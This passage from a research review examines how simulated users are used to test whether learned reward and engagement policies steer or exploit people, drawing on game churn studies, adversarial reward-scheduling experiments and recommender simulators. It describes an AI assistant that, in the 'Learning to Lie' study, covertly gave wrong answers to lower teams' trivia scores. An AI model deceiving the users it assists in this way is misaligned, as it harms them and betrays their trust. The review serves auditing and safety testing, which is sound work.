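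Oh and Gobet found weaker results in new situations. All 14 of their trained models beat the best ordinary language model in the study on familiar experiments, but only three did so on 18 experiments of kinds outside the training data. Binz and colleagues had found that Centaur generalised to several new tasks, and larger models generalise better, so it remains unsettled how well such models handle new situations. But a month of a mobile game is very different from a psychology experiment, and a studio would be unwise to assume that Centaur can predict how players will behave in one. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) favours such simulators but says that they need continual calibration against new human data.

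There is some evidence that simulated participants can help researchers develop theories before testing them on people. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents developed theories from experiments on Centaur, each with 25 simulated participants. The researchers then tested the theories on ten experiments with people, and report that such theories can generalise to humans. A studio could similarly use a simulator to find a suspicious bonus pattern, then look for it in real players.

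Orr, Pirolli and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, object that Centaur models behaviour without cognition. This matters more for detecting exploitation than for predicting the next click, because a model of choices alone includes no considered judgement to compare those choices with. For prediction it may not matter, and Namazova and colleagues agree that a simulator needn't explain anything.

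Another option is to give an ordinary language model a description of a player and ask what that player would do. This needs no logs, but users simulated this way have other faults, such as being too cooperative. Melhart, Barthet and Yannakakis (2025) tested a related ability in *Can Large Language Models Capture Video Game Engagement?* They showed models footage from 20 shooting games and asked whether a viewer's engagement was rising or falling. The best approach had an average accuracy score (F1) of 0.60, where 1 is perfect, and the models generally did worse than human annotators. Because the models were predicting the engagement of viewers, not players, the study provides little evidence about when a player would quit.

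### A full case: Angry Birds

In *Predicting Game Difficulty and Churn Without Players*, Roohi, Relas and colleagues (2020) tried to predict the pass rate and churn rate for each level of Angry Birds Dream Blast, a free mobile puzzle game. The pass rate was the average, across players, of 1 divided by the number of attempts each player needed. The churn rate was the share of players who tried the level and then stayed away from the game for at least seven days. The researchers had both figures for 168 levels, from 95,266 players.

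They first trained a bot to play each level by reinforcement learning, which took about 60 hours per level and meant giving the bot four times as many moves as a human gets. They then used a simple regression to estimate from the bot's results how hard people would find the level. But every bot had played its level from scratch, whereas the people who reach level 150 are those who didn't give up earlier.

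The team added a population of 2,000 simulated players, each with a level of skill, persistence and tendency to get bored. At each level of the game, the program draws a random number near the player's skill and another near its persistence. If the skill number is at least as high as the level's difficulty, the player passes. If not, the skill number goes up a little to represent learning. The player then quits if its attempts exceed the persistence number, and otherwise tries again. A player that passes may still quit out of boredom. Copies of the remaining players then replace those that quit, and the population moves on to the next level.

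For example, a simulated player whose skill starts at 0.45 and rises by 0.1 with each failure would fail a level of difficulty 0.6 twice, at 0.45 and 0.55, and pass on the third attempt, at 0.65. A player with a persistence of 2.5 makes that third attempt, but one with a persistence of 1.5 quits after the second. The less persistent players drop out over many levels, which explains why hard levels late in the game drive away fewer people than hard levels early on.

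Roohi and colleagues had averages for each level to match, so they minimised the squared error between simulated and real rates rather than maximising a likelihood over individual choices. They fitted ten settings this way, including average persistence and how much it varies. They then checked the predictions on levels left out of the fitting.

| Prediction for levels left out | Bots and regression only | With simulated population |
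|---|---|---|
| Average error in pass rate | 11.2 percentage points | 11.5 percentage points |
| Average error in quitting rate | 0.87 percentage points | 0.61 percentage points |

Simulating a population of players cut the error in predicted quitting by 30% but did not improve predictions of the pass rate. Redrawing each player's skill and persistence at random for every level helped the quitting predictions most. When the team removed these draws, so that each player had the same skill and persistence at every level, the squared error in quitting rose from 0.00008 to 0.00014, slightly worse than with no population at all. The main source of error in predicted quitting was the bots' estimates of pass rates. Replacing them with the real pass rates cut the squared error by 71%.

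In *Predicting Game Difficulty and Engagement Using AI Players*, Roohi, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2021) let the bots search ahead before each move and used statistics from their best runs. These changes reduced the squared error in predicted pass rates by about 27%, from 0.0195 to 0.0142, but barely changed the error in predicted quitting rates.

These are good results for a model with so few parts, and they come from real players of a commercial game. But both studies tested only whether the model could fill in the averages for levels people had already played. Neither team used it to find bad levels before release, which both left for later work. The bots couldn't make in-app purchases, so the model doesn't cover spending. Neither team changed the game's rewards and checked whether the simulated players reacted as people did, which a test of a bonus policy would need. "Persistence"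 in the model is only the number of failures it takes to make a player quit, so it doesn't distinguish a person who enjoys a hard level from one who can't stop playing.

### Users who like everything

Another problem with logs is that they mostly record what people chose to do. Huang, Oosterhuis and colleagues (2020), in *Keeping Dataset Biases out of the Simulation*, studied how this affects simulated users of recommender systems. In one public dataset, 24.6% of ratings were the highest score when people chose which items to rate, compared with 2.6% when the items were picked at random. People tend to rate what they like, so a model fitted to the ratings they chose to give produces simulated users who like too many items and click too often.

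The standard correction is to divide the weight of each rating by the probability that it would appear in the log. Suppose a person likes 10 items out of 100 and rates half of what they like but only 5% of the rest. The log will contain about 5 liked items and 4.5 disliked ones, so they would appear to like more than half of everything. Counting each liked rating as 2 and each disliked rating as 20 restores the totals to 10 and 90.

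Huang and colleagues trained one policy on simulated users corrected for bias in the logs and another on uncorrected users. The policy with uncorrected users collected more clicks during training. But when they ran both policies on a third set of simulated users, built from ratings of randomly picked items, the policy trained on corrected users did better in most comparisons. The correction relies on estimated probabilities, and it did some harm when the logs had little bias. The final test also used simulated users rather than real people, though they were built from better data.

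Simulated users who are too eager to keep playing could cause both false positives and false negatives in a test for exploitation. They may keep playing under any policy, which can make a policy look exploitative even if real players would find it easy to stop. They may also keep playing under a policy that would wear real players out, which would hide the drop in player numbers that should have served as a warning.

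### Scripted accounts on a live platform

A sock puppet audit runs scripted accounts against a platform's real policy to find out what the policy does, so the scripts don't need to behave like real people.

The hard part is deciding what to compare the accounts with. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) had bots replay the viewing histories of real people. Some bots then kept watching what the person had watched next, while others followed a fixed rule for picking from YouTube's recommendations. On average, the bots that relied on recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those the real people had chosen, and the gap was largest for people who watched a lot of partisan content. Without the first group of bots, an auditor could not have told whether partisan recommendations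 came from the algorithm or from the person's own habits.

Such a study measures exposure, meaning what the policy shows to an account with a given history. It can't measure the effect on a person, because a bot has no opinions to change and doesn't get tired. A real viewer might have believed the videos or regretted staying up to watch them, and the study would not show it.

The script also limits which exposures the audit can find, because a learned policy's output depends on what the account does. For example, if the account never tries to leave, the audit can't find what the policy offers people who do.

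## Reward schedules designed on user models and then tried on people

In a few experiments, researchers have trained a policy on simulated users and then run it on real people. These experiments are the most direct evidence on how far to trust a simulated test, because they show how much of the simulated effect carries over. In the best-studied task, the policy controls only the timing of rewards, much as a bonus policy in a mobile game might.

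### Twenty-five rewards for each square

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) describe the fullest of these experiments. A person picks one of two squares 100 times. After each pick, they see a smiley face if they earned a cent and a sad face if they didn't. Before each pick, a policy decides whether the left square, the right square, both or neither will pay. Its goal is to get the person to pick one of the squares, called the target, as often as possible. It can't do this by assigning more rewards to the target, because it has to assign exactly 25 to each square over the session.

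The policy steers the person by placing rewards where they won't see them. The person neither receives nor sees a reward on the square they didn't pick, but it still counts towards that square's 25. So the policy can use up the other square's rewards while the person is picking the target square.

The researchers first built a user model by fitting a recurrent neural network, which keeps a running memory of past events, to the choices of 484 people who had done the task under ordinary schedules. They then froze the network and trained a policy on it by reinforcement learning, rewarding the policy each time the network picked the target. Training took hundreds of thousands of steps, far too many to run on people. Finally, they ran the policy on 157 new people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In these sessions the network only tracked each person's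 choices instead of making its own, and the policy used the network's memory of those choices to place the next rewards.

The network had picked the target 76.4% of the time. The people picked it 70% of the time. Someone with no preference would pick each square half the time, so the policy moved the network by 26.4 percentage points and the people by 20. About three quarters of the simulated steering therefore carried over. (The 50% is an assumption, since the researchers did not run a random schedule alongside for comparison. It is a safe one unless people favour one side of the screen.)

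Some of the loss probably comes from people being hard to model. To check their method, Dezfouli and colleagues repeated the procedure with 1,000 simulated Q-learners, which keep a running estimate of the reward from each option. They fitted a network to the Q-learners' choices, trained a policy on the network, and ran that policy on Q-learners. The network picked the target 73.8% of the time and the Q-learners 73.4%, so almost nothing was lost. The network fitted to people imitates them less accurately. Dezfouli and colleagues also suggest that the 157 people may have differed from the 484.

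How they selected the policy may also have widened the gap. They trained it with 18 combinations of settings, scored each one on the network at nine points during training, and kept the version with the highest score. The best of these 162 scores probably belongs to a policy that benefits from quirks of the network that people don't share. A studio that picks its bonus policy by simulated score should likewise expect the policy to do worse with real players than in simulation.

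### What the policy learned to do

In simulated sessions, the policy usually began by rewarding the target repeatedly until the simulated person settled on it. It then used up the other square's rewards where the person would not see them. It also rewarded the target less often to save some rewards for later, which hardly changed the person's choices. If the person switched to the other square, the policy briefly rewarded the target more often to bring them back.

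Some simulated people tended to alternate, trying the other square, finding nothing, and going back to the target on the next pick. The policy learned to put a reward on the other square just after they had left it.

No one programmed these tactics. In the puzzle game, they would mean generous bonuses for new players, fewer for settled ones, and a small burst for anyone who seems about to leave. Someone at the studio who saw this pattern on a dashboard could mistake it for good customer care.

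In the first half of the session, the policy trained on Q-learners gave the target only a few rewards and the other square none. That was enough to keep the Q-learner on the target 70% to 80% of the time, because the other square had never given it a reward. The policy used up the other square's rewards only towards the end, while rewarding the target more often to cancel out their effect.

### The right policy on the wrong users

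The two policies rely on different habits, so each works poorly on the other's users. Dezfouli and colleagues measured how poorly by swapping them. The *Supplementary Information for Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* specifies that both swaps used fitted networks as the simulated users.

| Policy trained on | Tested on | Share of picks on the target |
|---|---|---|
| Network fitted to people | The same network | 76.4% |
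| Network fitted to people | 157 real people | 70% |
| Network fitted to people | Network fitted to Q-learners | 55.2% |
| Network fitted to Q-learners | The same network | 73.8% |
| Network fitted to Q-learners | Network fitted to people | 58.1% |

Suppose a studio owned the policy in the first three rows and, without knowing how people respond to it, tested it on simulated Q-learners, a reasonable choice because Q-learning is a standard model in psychology. The simulated users would choose the target 55.2% of the time, and the studio would conclude that the policy was close to neutral. But the same policy steers real people about four times as strongly. The test would be falsely reassuring even though Q-learners can be steered, since a policy trained for them gets them to choose the target over 73% of the time.

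The last two rows show the opposite mistake. A studio that trained and tested a policy on Q-learners would report strong steering, but the best available estimate for people is only 58.1%. That estimate comes from the fitted network because nobody ran this policy on people. The network overestimated the other policy's effect by about a third, so the true figure may be even lower.

So when simulated users are inaccurate, the direction of a test's error depends on how the policy was trained. A finished policy that learned from real people will tend to look harmless, while one trained from scratch on the simulated users will tend to look more powerful than it is.

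### Mistakes and misplaced trust

Dezfouli and colleagues ran two further experiments, in which the policy controlled something other than the timing of rewards. In the first, a person watched a series of shapes, pressing the space bar for the common one and not pressing it for the rare one. The common shape always made up 90% of the 350 trials. The policy controlled only the order of the shapes and was designed to cause as many mistakes as possible. It received no information about the person's performance.

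The researchers fitted the user model to 770 people who saw the shapes in random order. They then tried the policy on 139 new people, who made 11.7 mistakes on average, compared with 9.5 under the random order. Changing only the order of the shapes thus raised mistakes by 23%. The policy placed more of the rare shapes late in the session, when people's concentration had slipped, but didn't bunch them all at the end, where people would have been ready for them. The random order is a neutral comparison, which makes the effect easier to believe, but the researchers excluded anyone who made 32 mistakes or more, and these may be the people it would be most useful to study.

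The second of these experiments was a trust game. In each of ten rounds, an investor receives 20 units of money and sends any part of it to a trustee. The trustee receives triple that amount and returns as much as they like. If the investor sends 10, the trustee receives 30, and returning 10 leaves both with 20. People played the investor, and the policy played the trustee. The user model was built from data on 232 people who had played with a trustee that returned random shares.

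Dezfouli and colleagues trained two policies on this model, one selfish and one fair. They rewarded the selfish policy for its own earnings and tried it on 209 people. It returned large shares early on, cut them sharply once people had begun to trust it, and returned nothing in the last round. They rewarded the fair policy for ending the game with equal earnings and tried it on 155 people. Both policies worked on people, though slightly less well than in simulation. The selfish policy earned more than either the fair policy or a random trustee, and the fair policy left the smallest gap between the players' earnings.

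Both policies used the same predictions of how people would respond and differed only in the training reward. A user model accurate enough to help people can therefore also be used to exploit them, so a simulator's accuracy isn't evidence that a studio's policy is benign.

### A competition to steer people

The two-squares task comes from the Choice Engineering Competition. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) invited researchers to design schedules that would steer people towards the target, with 25 rewards assigned to each side. The aim was to test whether choice engineering, which uses mathematical models of choice, would do better than psychological intuition. In the fixed track, each entry was a complete schedule written in advance, one of about 6 × 10⁴⁶ possible schedules. In the adaptive track, each entry was a program that placed each reward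 after seeing the person's choices so far.

The announcement included simulations on a Q-learner. An intuitive schedule, which put all the target's rewards first and all the other option's rewards last, got the Q-learner to choose the target 55% of the time. A fixed schedule optimised for Q-learners reached 64%. Dan and Loewenstein also optimised a schedule for a rival model called CATIE (Contingent Average, Trend, Inertia and Exploration). CATIE's simulated people judge an option partly by the rewards it gave in similar circumstances, and they also follow trends, repeat their previous choices and sometimes explore. The schedule built for them got the Q-learner to choose the target only 53% of the time, less than the intuitive one. The difference was larger with adaptive schedules, where the one built for Q-learners reached 70% and the one built for CATIE reached 52%.

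The competition then tested the entries on 3,521 people from Mechanical Turk, each of whom was given a single entry. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025), the organisers' account of the results, concludes that choice engineering was the most successful approach. According to Technion UK's *Beyond intuition* (2025), the winning schedule was built on CATIE and did significantly better than schedules based on Q-learning or on intuition alone.

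This is roughly the reverse of the order in the simulations. A tester who had used Q-learners to rank fixed schedules would have put the one built on CATIE at the bottom, below a simple rule of thumb. The comparison is loose, because the schedules in the announcement were not necessarily the ones that people later faced. But it suggests that a rough simulator is not always good enough for ranking. The ranking is reliable only if the simulator's errors affect all the candidates in much the same way, and schedules designed for Q-learners naturally do better when tested on Q-learners.

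Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, report that their adaptive program, RaCaS, beat every other entry in either track, so the CATIE schedule can only have won the fixed track. The 262 people who faced one of RaCaS's two versions chose the target 69.8% of the time. RaCaS came from a psychological hunch, whereas the CATIE schedule came from a mathematical model.

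Even in the fixed track, a schedule designed by intuition may have come close to winning. *Behind RaCaS*, the team's informal account, reports that the team's best fixed schedule reached about 64%, which was not significantly different from the winner's result. The team designed that schedule by hand, using the idea that people rarely switch right after a reward. This is compatible with the organisers' result if the CATIE schedule's clear lead was over the intuitive entries as a group.

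### The appeal of a pattern

The idea behind RaCaS came from watching people do the task. Colleagues who tried the team's early schedules kept saying they had worked out the logic. The team guessed that people enjoy a pattern they can predict, and will stay with an option that has one even if its rewards are no better.

RaCaS therefore rewards the target in a regular pattern. It first rewards every second pick of the target, then every third, fourth and fifth, and later shortens the gaps again. If the person tries the other side, the pattern stops and resumes only when they have committed to the target again. RaCaS places rewards on the other side either at the same time as a reward on the target, when the person will almost certainly pick the target, or in a batch at the end.

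A standard learning model has no way of enjoying a pattern. Consider a simulated player in the bonus game who follows the Rescorla-Wagner rule with a learning rate of 0.2, so that each round moves the player's expectation a fifth of the way towards the bonus that actually arrived. Suppose every fourth round pays a bonus worth 1. After a while, the player's expectation repeats the same cycle:

| Moment in the cycle | Bonus expected from the next round |
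|---|---|
| Just after a bonus | 0.34 |
| One round without | 0.27 |
| Two rounds without | 0.22 |
| Three rounds without, bonus now due | 0.17 |

The simulated player's expectation of a bonus averages 0.25, as it would if bonuses came at random a quarter of the time. But it is highest just after a bonus, when the next one is furthest away, and lowest when the next round is certain to bring one. A person who had spotted the pattern would have the opposite expectations, and might well play three more rounds to reach the next bonus. A studio that tested regular bonuses on simulated players like this one could conclude that regularity makes hardly any difference, which would be falsely reassuring if real players are drawn to it.

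Richer models might do better. CATIE, which draws on outcomes from similar past circumstances, could in principle learn that a bonus tends to follow three empty rounds. But learning to predict the pattern would not necessarily reproduce an attraction to it. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues argue that the regularity itself attracted people, and that models based only on learning from rewards may therefore be incomplete.

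Their experiment does not prove this, because RaCaS both gave the target's rewards a regular pattern and hid the other side's rewards, so that people who tried the other side usually found little there. From what they had seen, the target gave rewards more often, so an ordinary reward learner would have come to prefer it too. Separating the two effects would take a version that hides just as many rewards but scatters the target's rewards irregularly. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues call for experiments that vary the regularity, and they acknowledge that a sense of control or a dislike of risk could also explain the result.

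Still, RaCaS got 69.8% with a few handwritten rules, about the same as the 70% Dezfouli and colleagues got with a policy trained on a neural network. The two results come from separate experiments, so they aren't directly comparable, but they show that a designer can steer people this strongly without an accurate model of them. If a policy optimised on a user model fails to find a way of steering people, a simple method that the model can't represent may still work. One could look for such gaps by running RaCaS on the network fitted to 484 people. If RaCaS failed to steer the network, the network would be missing some feature of human behaviour that RaCaS relies on.

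### When the simulated players got it right

The closest match between simulated and real players comes from a policy designed to help players. *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) studies a game in which four players share a pool of resources. In each round, a policy divides resources from the pool among the players, and each player decides how much to give back. What they give back grows by 40%. If they keep too much, the pool runs out and the game ends.

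Koster and colleagues fitted recurrent neural networks to several hundred games played by people, then trained a policy on these virtual players to maximise the total that players kept over the whole game. When they tried the policy on 40 new groups of people, the total was about 150% higher than under the best of three simple rules for sharing. The simulations had also predicted the spread of results. Under each of the four ways of sharing, simulated and real groups overlapped closely in how much they kept, how unequal they were, how many players remained active and how long the pool lasted.

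The training data probably explains part of this. The networks were trained on games that people had played under many sharing rules, from equal shares to shares that depended entirely on what each player had given back, so the data included responses to both generous and harsh treatment. A user model trained on a bonus game that has always used one schedule would have no data on how people respond to other schedules.

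Koster and colleagues also used data from their first experiments to train a new version of the policy, then tried that version on people as well. *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* describes the same process for an earlier investment game, in which the policy's training reward was players' votes. The team fits virtual players to data, trains a policy on them, tests it on new people, and can use the results to correct the virtual players. Dezfouli and colleagues propose something similar for cases where a schedule doesn't work on people as it did in simulation. In a test for exploitation, though, each repetition exposes more people to a policy that may be harmful.

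### Was anyone worse off?

Steering someone towards a square on a screen does them no obvious harm, but the people in these experiments were trying to earn money, so their earnings give at least a rough measure of loss.

Shani-Narkiss and colleagues describe the attraction to regularity as costly. People who faced RaCaS earned about 25 rewards on average, no more than they would have earned by picking at random. Those who divided their picks fairly evenly between the two sides earned 28, compared with 24.6 for the rest, a difference of about three cents at one cent per reward.

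Even this small loss depends on the comparison. Under a neutral schedule that scatters 25 rewards at random on each side, a quarter of all picks are rewarded, so a person gets about 25 rewards whatever they do. On average, people got no fewer rewards under RaCaS, and they lost only by comparison with what a more curious person could have found. People who explored got more rewards partly because RaCaS left many of the other side's rewards for the final trials, where anyone who switched would find them. RaCaS steered people strongly without leaving them worse off than a neutral policy would have, so it does not meet the definition of exploitation.

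A later experiment did measure a loss. In *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025), 25 teams of three students answered trivia questions with an AI assistant. After an honest opening period, the assistant tried to lower the team's score without the students' knowledge. It planned its answers using a model of how the team's trust would change. For some teams this was a neural network fitted to data, and for the others a simpler model from psychology.

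With the neural network as the user model, the assistant lowered the teams' scores significantly compared with the opening period. With the psychological model, the drop was smaller and could have been chance (p = 0.12). The two drops differed significantly, so the choice of user model apparently determined how much the policy harmed real people. A safety test that used only the psychological model would probably have underestimated the danger.

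This evidence is weaker than it looks, because only 12 or 13 teams worked with each version of the assistant, and the two versions differed in more than the user model. For example, they planned over different distances and were trained on slightly different rewards. In the version of the paper published a year later, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) add that the psychological model predicted how people rate their teammates almost as well as the other model did. If so, a modest difference in predictive accuracy can accompany a large difference in harm. The assistant also gave wrong answers on purpose, which is very different from choosing when to pay a bonus.

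### A hundred clicks for a few cents

The 70% can't be assumed to hold in a real game. Dezfouli and colleagues paid people 40 cents for taking part in the two-squares task and a cent for each smiley face, so nobody had much reason to think hard about where the rewards were. With more at stake, people might explore more and be harder to steer. On the other hand, the rule of 25 rewards for each side restricts the policy, whereas a game company can reward the behaviour it wants more heavily, change the size of a bonus, or say that an offer ends in ten minutes.

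The sessions were also short. Over a month with the same bonus schedule, a player might work it out and grow tired of it, or might form a habit, and the experiments don't show which would happen. Koster and colleagues' simulation predicted that games under the trained policy would last an average of 271 rounds. This was well beyond the range observed in people, who played no more than 40 rounds in the first experiment.

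A bigger difference is that the paid volunteers had agreed to finish. None of the 100 picks was a decision to stop, so the user models for this task never had to predict one, yet stopping is the decision that matters most for an engagement policy. People also have no considered opinion about whether to pick the left square or the right one. It may be much harder to influence a player who meant to be in bed by eleven and so has a reason to resist the next round.

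The comparison between user models does carry over, because every policy in the two-squares task was tested under the same rules and small stakes. If the wrong user model can hide most of a policy's effect in a task with two options and one kind of reward, it can surely do so in a game with hundreds of levels.

### Looking for steering in the logs

An auditor might avoid some of these problems by looking for signs of steering in what real people have already done. *Attractor Inversion* (George, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to do this, based on the two-squares task and the task with common and rare shapes. It replaces the larger networks of earlier work with networks that have only four internal units, which makes it possible to map how a person's preferences move.

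The map shows where a preference settles if the same outcome keeps repeating, which is called a fixed point. For the simple player described above, the expected bonus would fall to zero over a long run of rounds without a bonus and stay there. According to the abstract of *Attractor Inversion*, the fixed point for unrewarded choices moved from −0.24 under ordinary schedules to +1.11 under the trained policy. If these are log-odds, as the units in the abstract suggest, a person who keeps getting nothing from an option would settle into choosing it about 75% of the time under the trained policy, up from about 44% under ordinary schedules.

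The proposed audit fits a tiny network to each user's behaviour log, finds this fixed point, and flags users whose fixed point has drifted outside the natural range. George and colleagues also report that people's fixed points beforehand predict their susceptibility (correlation −0.60), and that the 36% who resisted started out nearly indifferent. However, if susceptibility means the change from a person's starting point, measurement error alone would produce a negative correlation, because anyone whose starting point was measured too low would seem to have risen.

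This kind of audit would suit a regulator or researcher who has access to a company's logs but not its policy. The logs would already record how real users responded, so the audit would not depend on simulated users responding accurately to a policy that was new to them. But it could detect steering only after it had happened, and it could not show whether users minded being steered.

The natural range would be the hardest part to get. Hundreds of people had done the laboratory task under ordinary schedules, but a game that has run a learned policy since launch has no such group. Players' behavior also changes for other reasons, such as new levels or school holidays, any of which could move the fixed point. A studio could deal with both problems by keeping a small, randomly chosen group of players on randomly timed bonuses and comparing everyone else with them over the same weeks.

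## When the tested policy takes users outside the data

The logs of the bonus game record how players behaved under the policy running at the time. If that policy gave a bonus every three or four rounds, the logs contain many players who have just gone three rounds without one and almost none who have gone fifteen. A formula or neural network produces a number for any input, so a user model fitted to these logs will still give a probability that a player continues after fifteen rounds without a bonus, even though the logs contain almost no evidence for it.

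Policy shift is the difference between the policy that produced the user model's data and the policy being tested. Raising a bonus from 50 coins to 55 is a small shift, and the user model will probably still be accurate. A policy that exploits people is likely to involve a larger shift, because training favours anything that raises the reward, which may include long gaps between bonuses and sudden bonuses for players about to leave. A designer's simple schedule would rarely have produced either, so the test may depend most on the situations with the least data.

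### How far a small error can spread

A standard result in reinforcement learning, the simulation lemma, limits how wrong a simulated score can be. Suppose the training reward at each step is between 0 and 1, and the simulator calculates it correctly. Suppose also that in every situation the simulator's probabilities for what happens next are within $\epsilon$ of the real ones in total variation, which is the share of probability that the model puts on the wrong outcomes. (If a player really returns with probability 80% and the model gives 85%, the error is 5%.) Then, for any policy,

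$$|V - \hat V| \le \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $V$ is the policy's real expected score, $\hat V$ is its simulated score and $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards.

With a discount of 0.9, the highest possible score is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If the error is 5% per step, the model can send 5% of players to the wrong situation at each step, and each of them can gain or lose up to 10 points of future reward. After discounting, that is 0.9 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.45 points per step. The same error can occur at every later step, which multiplies the total by 10, so the estimate may be off by up to 4.5 points. A policy with a simulated score of 5 could have a true score anywhere from 0.5 to 9.5.

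Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that this limit is too loose, because it allows the model to misplace the same players repeatedly. The largest error that can actually occur is

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon)},$$

which is 3.1 with the same numbers. Their worst case is easy to translate into the bonus game. A real player comes back every day, for a score of 10. The simulated player has a 5% chance each day of leaving for good, and scores 6.9. A model that is wrong by five percentage points about quitting would look quite respectable in a test of next-day predictions. If the discount is 0.99, so that the policy looks much further ahead, the same daily error can take 83 points off a maximum of 100.

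Steering is the difference between two policies' scores, so an error in either score affects it. If the simulator scores the learned policy too high and the neutral one too low, the measured steering could be off by as much as 6.2. This is the worst case, and the errors may partly cancel out when the two policies put players in similar situations.

### Accurate on the wrong players

The lemma requires the 5% limit to hold in every situation. Developers usually measure the average error on logs they held back from fitting, and those logs also come from the old policy.

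Suppose the user model is off by 2% in ordinary situations and by 60% for players on a long run of empty rounds. If the old policy put players in that position 1% of the time, the average error in the logs is 2.6%, so the model looks accurate. If the new policy puts them there half the time, the average error is 31%. A version of the lemma in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) uses an average error instead of a limit on the error in every situation, but it averages over the situations that the tested policy reaches.

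In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) make the same point about training. A model can be 99% accurate on average and still be wrong about one step that a policy learns to repeat. They propose fitting the simulator against an opponent that searches for the policy whose real and simulated scores differ most. In simulated control tasks, this reduced prediction error in the regions that mattered by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. Applying the method to the bonus game would mean collecting new data from players wherever the model is weakest, including under schedules the tester suspects are harmful.

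### Lucas's critique

Robert Lucas made a version of this argument about economic policy in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). He criticised using estimates of how people behaved under past government policies to predict the effects of a new one. People act partly on what they expect the government to do, so when the policy changes, their expectations change and the estimated relationships may no longer hold. The usual example is the link in older data between higher inflation and lower unemployment. If a government tries to use this link by keeping inflation high, people come to expect high inflation and set wages and prices accordingly, and the gain in employment disappears.

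Lucas's objection applies even where data are plentiful. The logs of the bonus game contain thousands of players who have gone three rounds without a bonus. Most of them carried on, because under the old policy a bonus usually came soon. Under a policy that gives fewer bonuses, players would learn not to expect one soon, and many might stop after three empty rounds. A user model whose only input is the number of empty rounds would predict the same behavior under both policies.

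Economists usually respond by modelling what stays the same when the policy changes, such as people's tastes, and deriving behaviour from that. A simulated Q-learner is a model of this kind, because its expectations come from the bonuses it receives and adjust to a new schedule. Simulating one helps only if people learn in roughly the same way. In the two-squares task, a policy that steered people strongly had little effect on simulated Q-learners.

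Refitting a studio's user model after launch may not solve the problem. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shop that uses a simulator of demand to decide how much to order. If the shop sells out, it doesn't learn whether customers would have bought more. The paper shows that when responses change only for actions the current policy never takes, the new data contain no sign of the change, and the accumulated loss can grow with the square of the time the system runs.

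Finding such changes requires trying the actions missing from the data. When mistakes are expensive and nothing may have changed, Parikh and colleagues favour a limited experiment that randomly departs from the policy for a sample of shops over a fixed period. In the bonus game, a studio could safely run such an experiment with slightly larger or later bonuses. But to learn how people respond to an abusive schedule, it would have to subject some of them to one.

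### Errors a policy uses and weaknesses a simulator lacks

The swapped policies in the two-squares task showed that policy shift can mislead a test in two ways. A policy trained on simulated users can look more powerful than it is because it relies on errors in the user model. One trained on real people can look harmless if it relies on a weakness that the user model lacks.

Most of the published evidence concerns policies that exploit simulator errors. This may be because developers notice when a policy earns less than the simulator predicted, while a policy whose harm to people doesn't appear in simulation may earn as much as the company hoped.

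In the best-known case, *Virtual-Taobao*, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2018) simulated Alibaba's shopping site, Taobao. They fitted simulated customers to about 400 million records of people searching the site, then trained a policy on those customers to rank products. They found that a powerful learning algorithm could easily produce a policy that did well in the simulator and poorly on the real site. They also noticed that the simulator was most realistic for policies similar to the old one, which offer little improvement. This is a problem when testing for exploitation, because policies that differ more from the old one are in greater need of testing.

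Their remedy was to reduce the training reward whenever the policy chose rankings more extreme than most of those in the logs. In live tests on Taobao, the restricted policy always sold more than the unrestricted one. It also beat two policies trained directly on the logs, with purchases on 10.1% of result pages, compared with 9.6% and 9.8%. So a simulator with serious errors can still produce a better policy if a constraint keeps the policy away from those errors.

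The way the team built the customers also mattered. Their method learned the customers' behaviour and the site's behaviour together, so that the simulated customers would respond sensibly to different rankings. To test it, they trained a policy in a simulator built from one day's data and ran it in simulators built from later data. When they used a simpler method that just copied the customers' recorded choices, the resulting policy did worse than random ranking a month later. The policy from the joint method held up better. (These later tests used simulated customers, so they show how the policies aged between simulators, not on the live site.)

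A simulation can still predict users' behavior fairly well after some policy shifts. Hsu, Mladenov and colleagues (2024), in *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems*, simulated new users of YouTube Music choosing artists they like from a list that adapts to their choices. They fitted the user model to data from an existing policy and used it to predict the effect of a new one. The simulation predicted that people would select 1.36% more artists and see 1.02% fewer. After launch, people selected 1.17% more and saw 0.78% fewer, although the rise in selections was not statistically significant. The user model also predicted when people would stop, which many simulators leave out. Hsu and colleagues attribute the result to varied training data and a new policy that was not radically different from the old one, and say they can't guarantee it in general. A change of about 1% is also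 far smaller than the twenty points of steering people showed in the two-squares task.

A harder test would fit a user model to data from before a game switched to a learned policy, then check whether the model predicts how players responded after the switch. *RL4RS* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2021) provides data for such a test from the item shop of a NetEase game, recorded before and after a reinforcement-learning policy went live. Purchases per session rose from 4.89 to 6.09, but other changes in the game may have contributed, and the data don't show whether players were glad of the extra purchases. The accompanying simulator treats a player who has left as one who stays and buys nothing, so researchers would need to change it before using it to study quitting.

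### What ensembles and pessimism can do

Later recommender systems discourage policies from using simulator errors with a penalty like the one in ByteDance's advertising system, which makes the simulated score pessimistic. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Alleviating Matthew Effect of Offline Reinforcement Learning in Interactive Recommendation*, for example, replace the predicted training reward $\hat r$ with

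$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\,p(s,a),$$

where $p$ is a penalty for uncertainty about choice $a$ in situation $s$, and $\lambda$ sets how cautious the policy should be.

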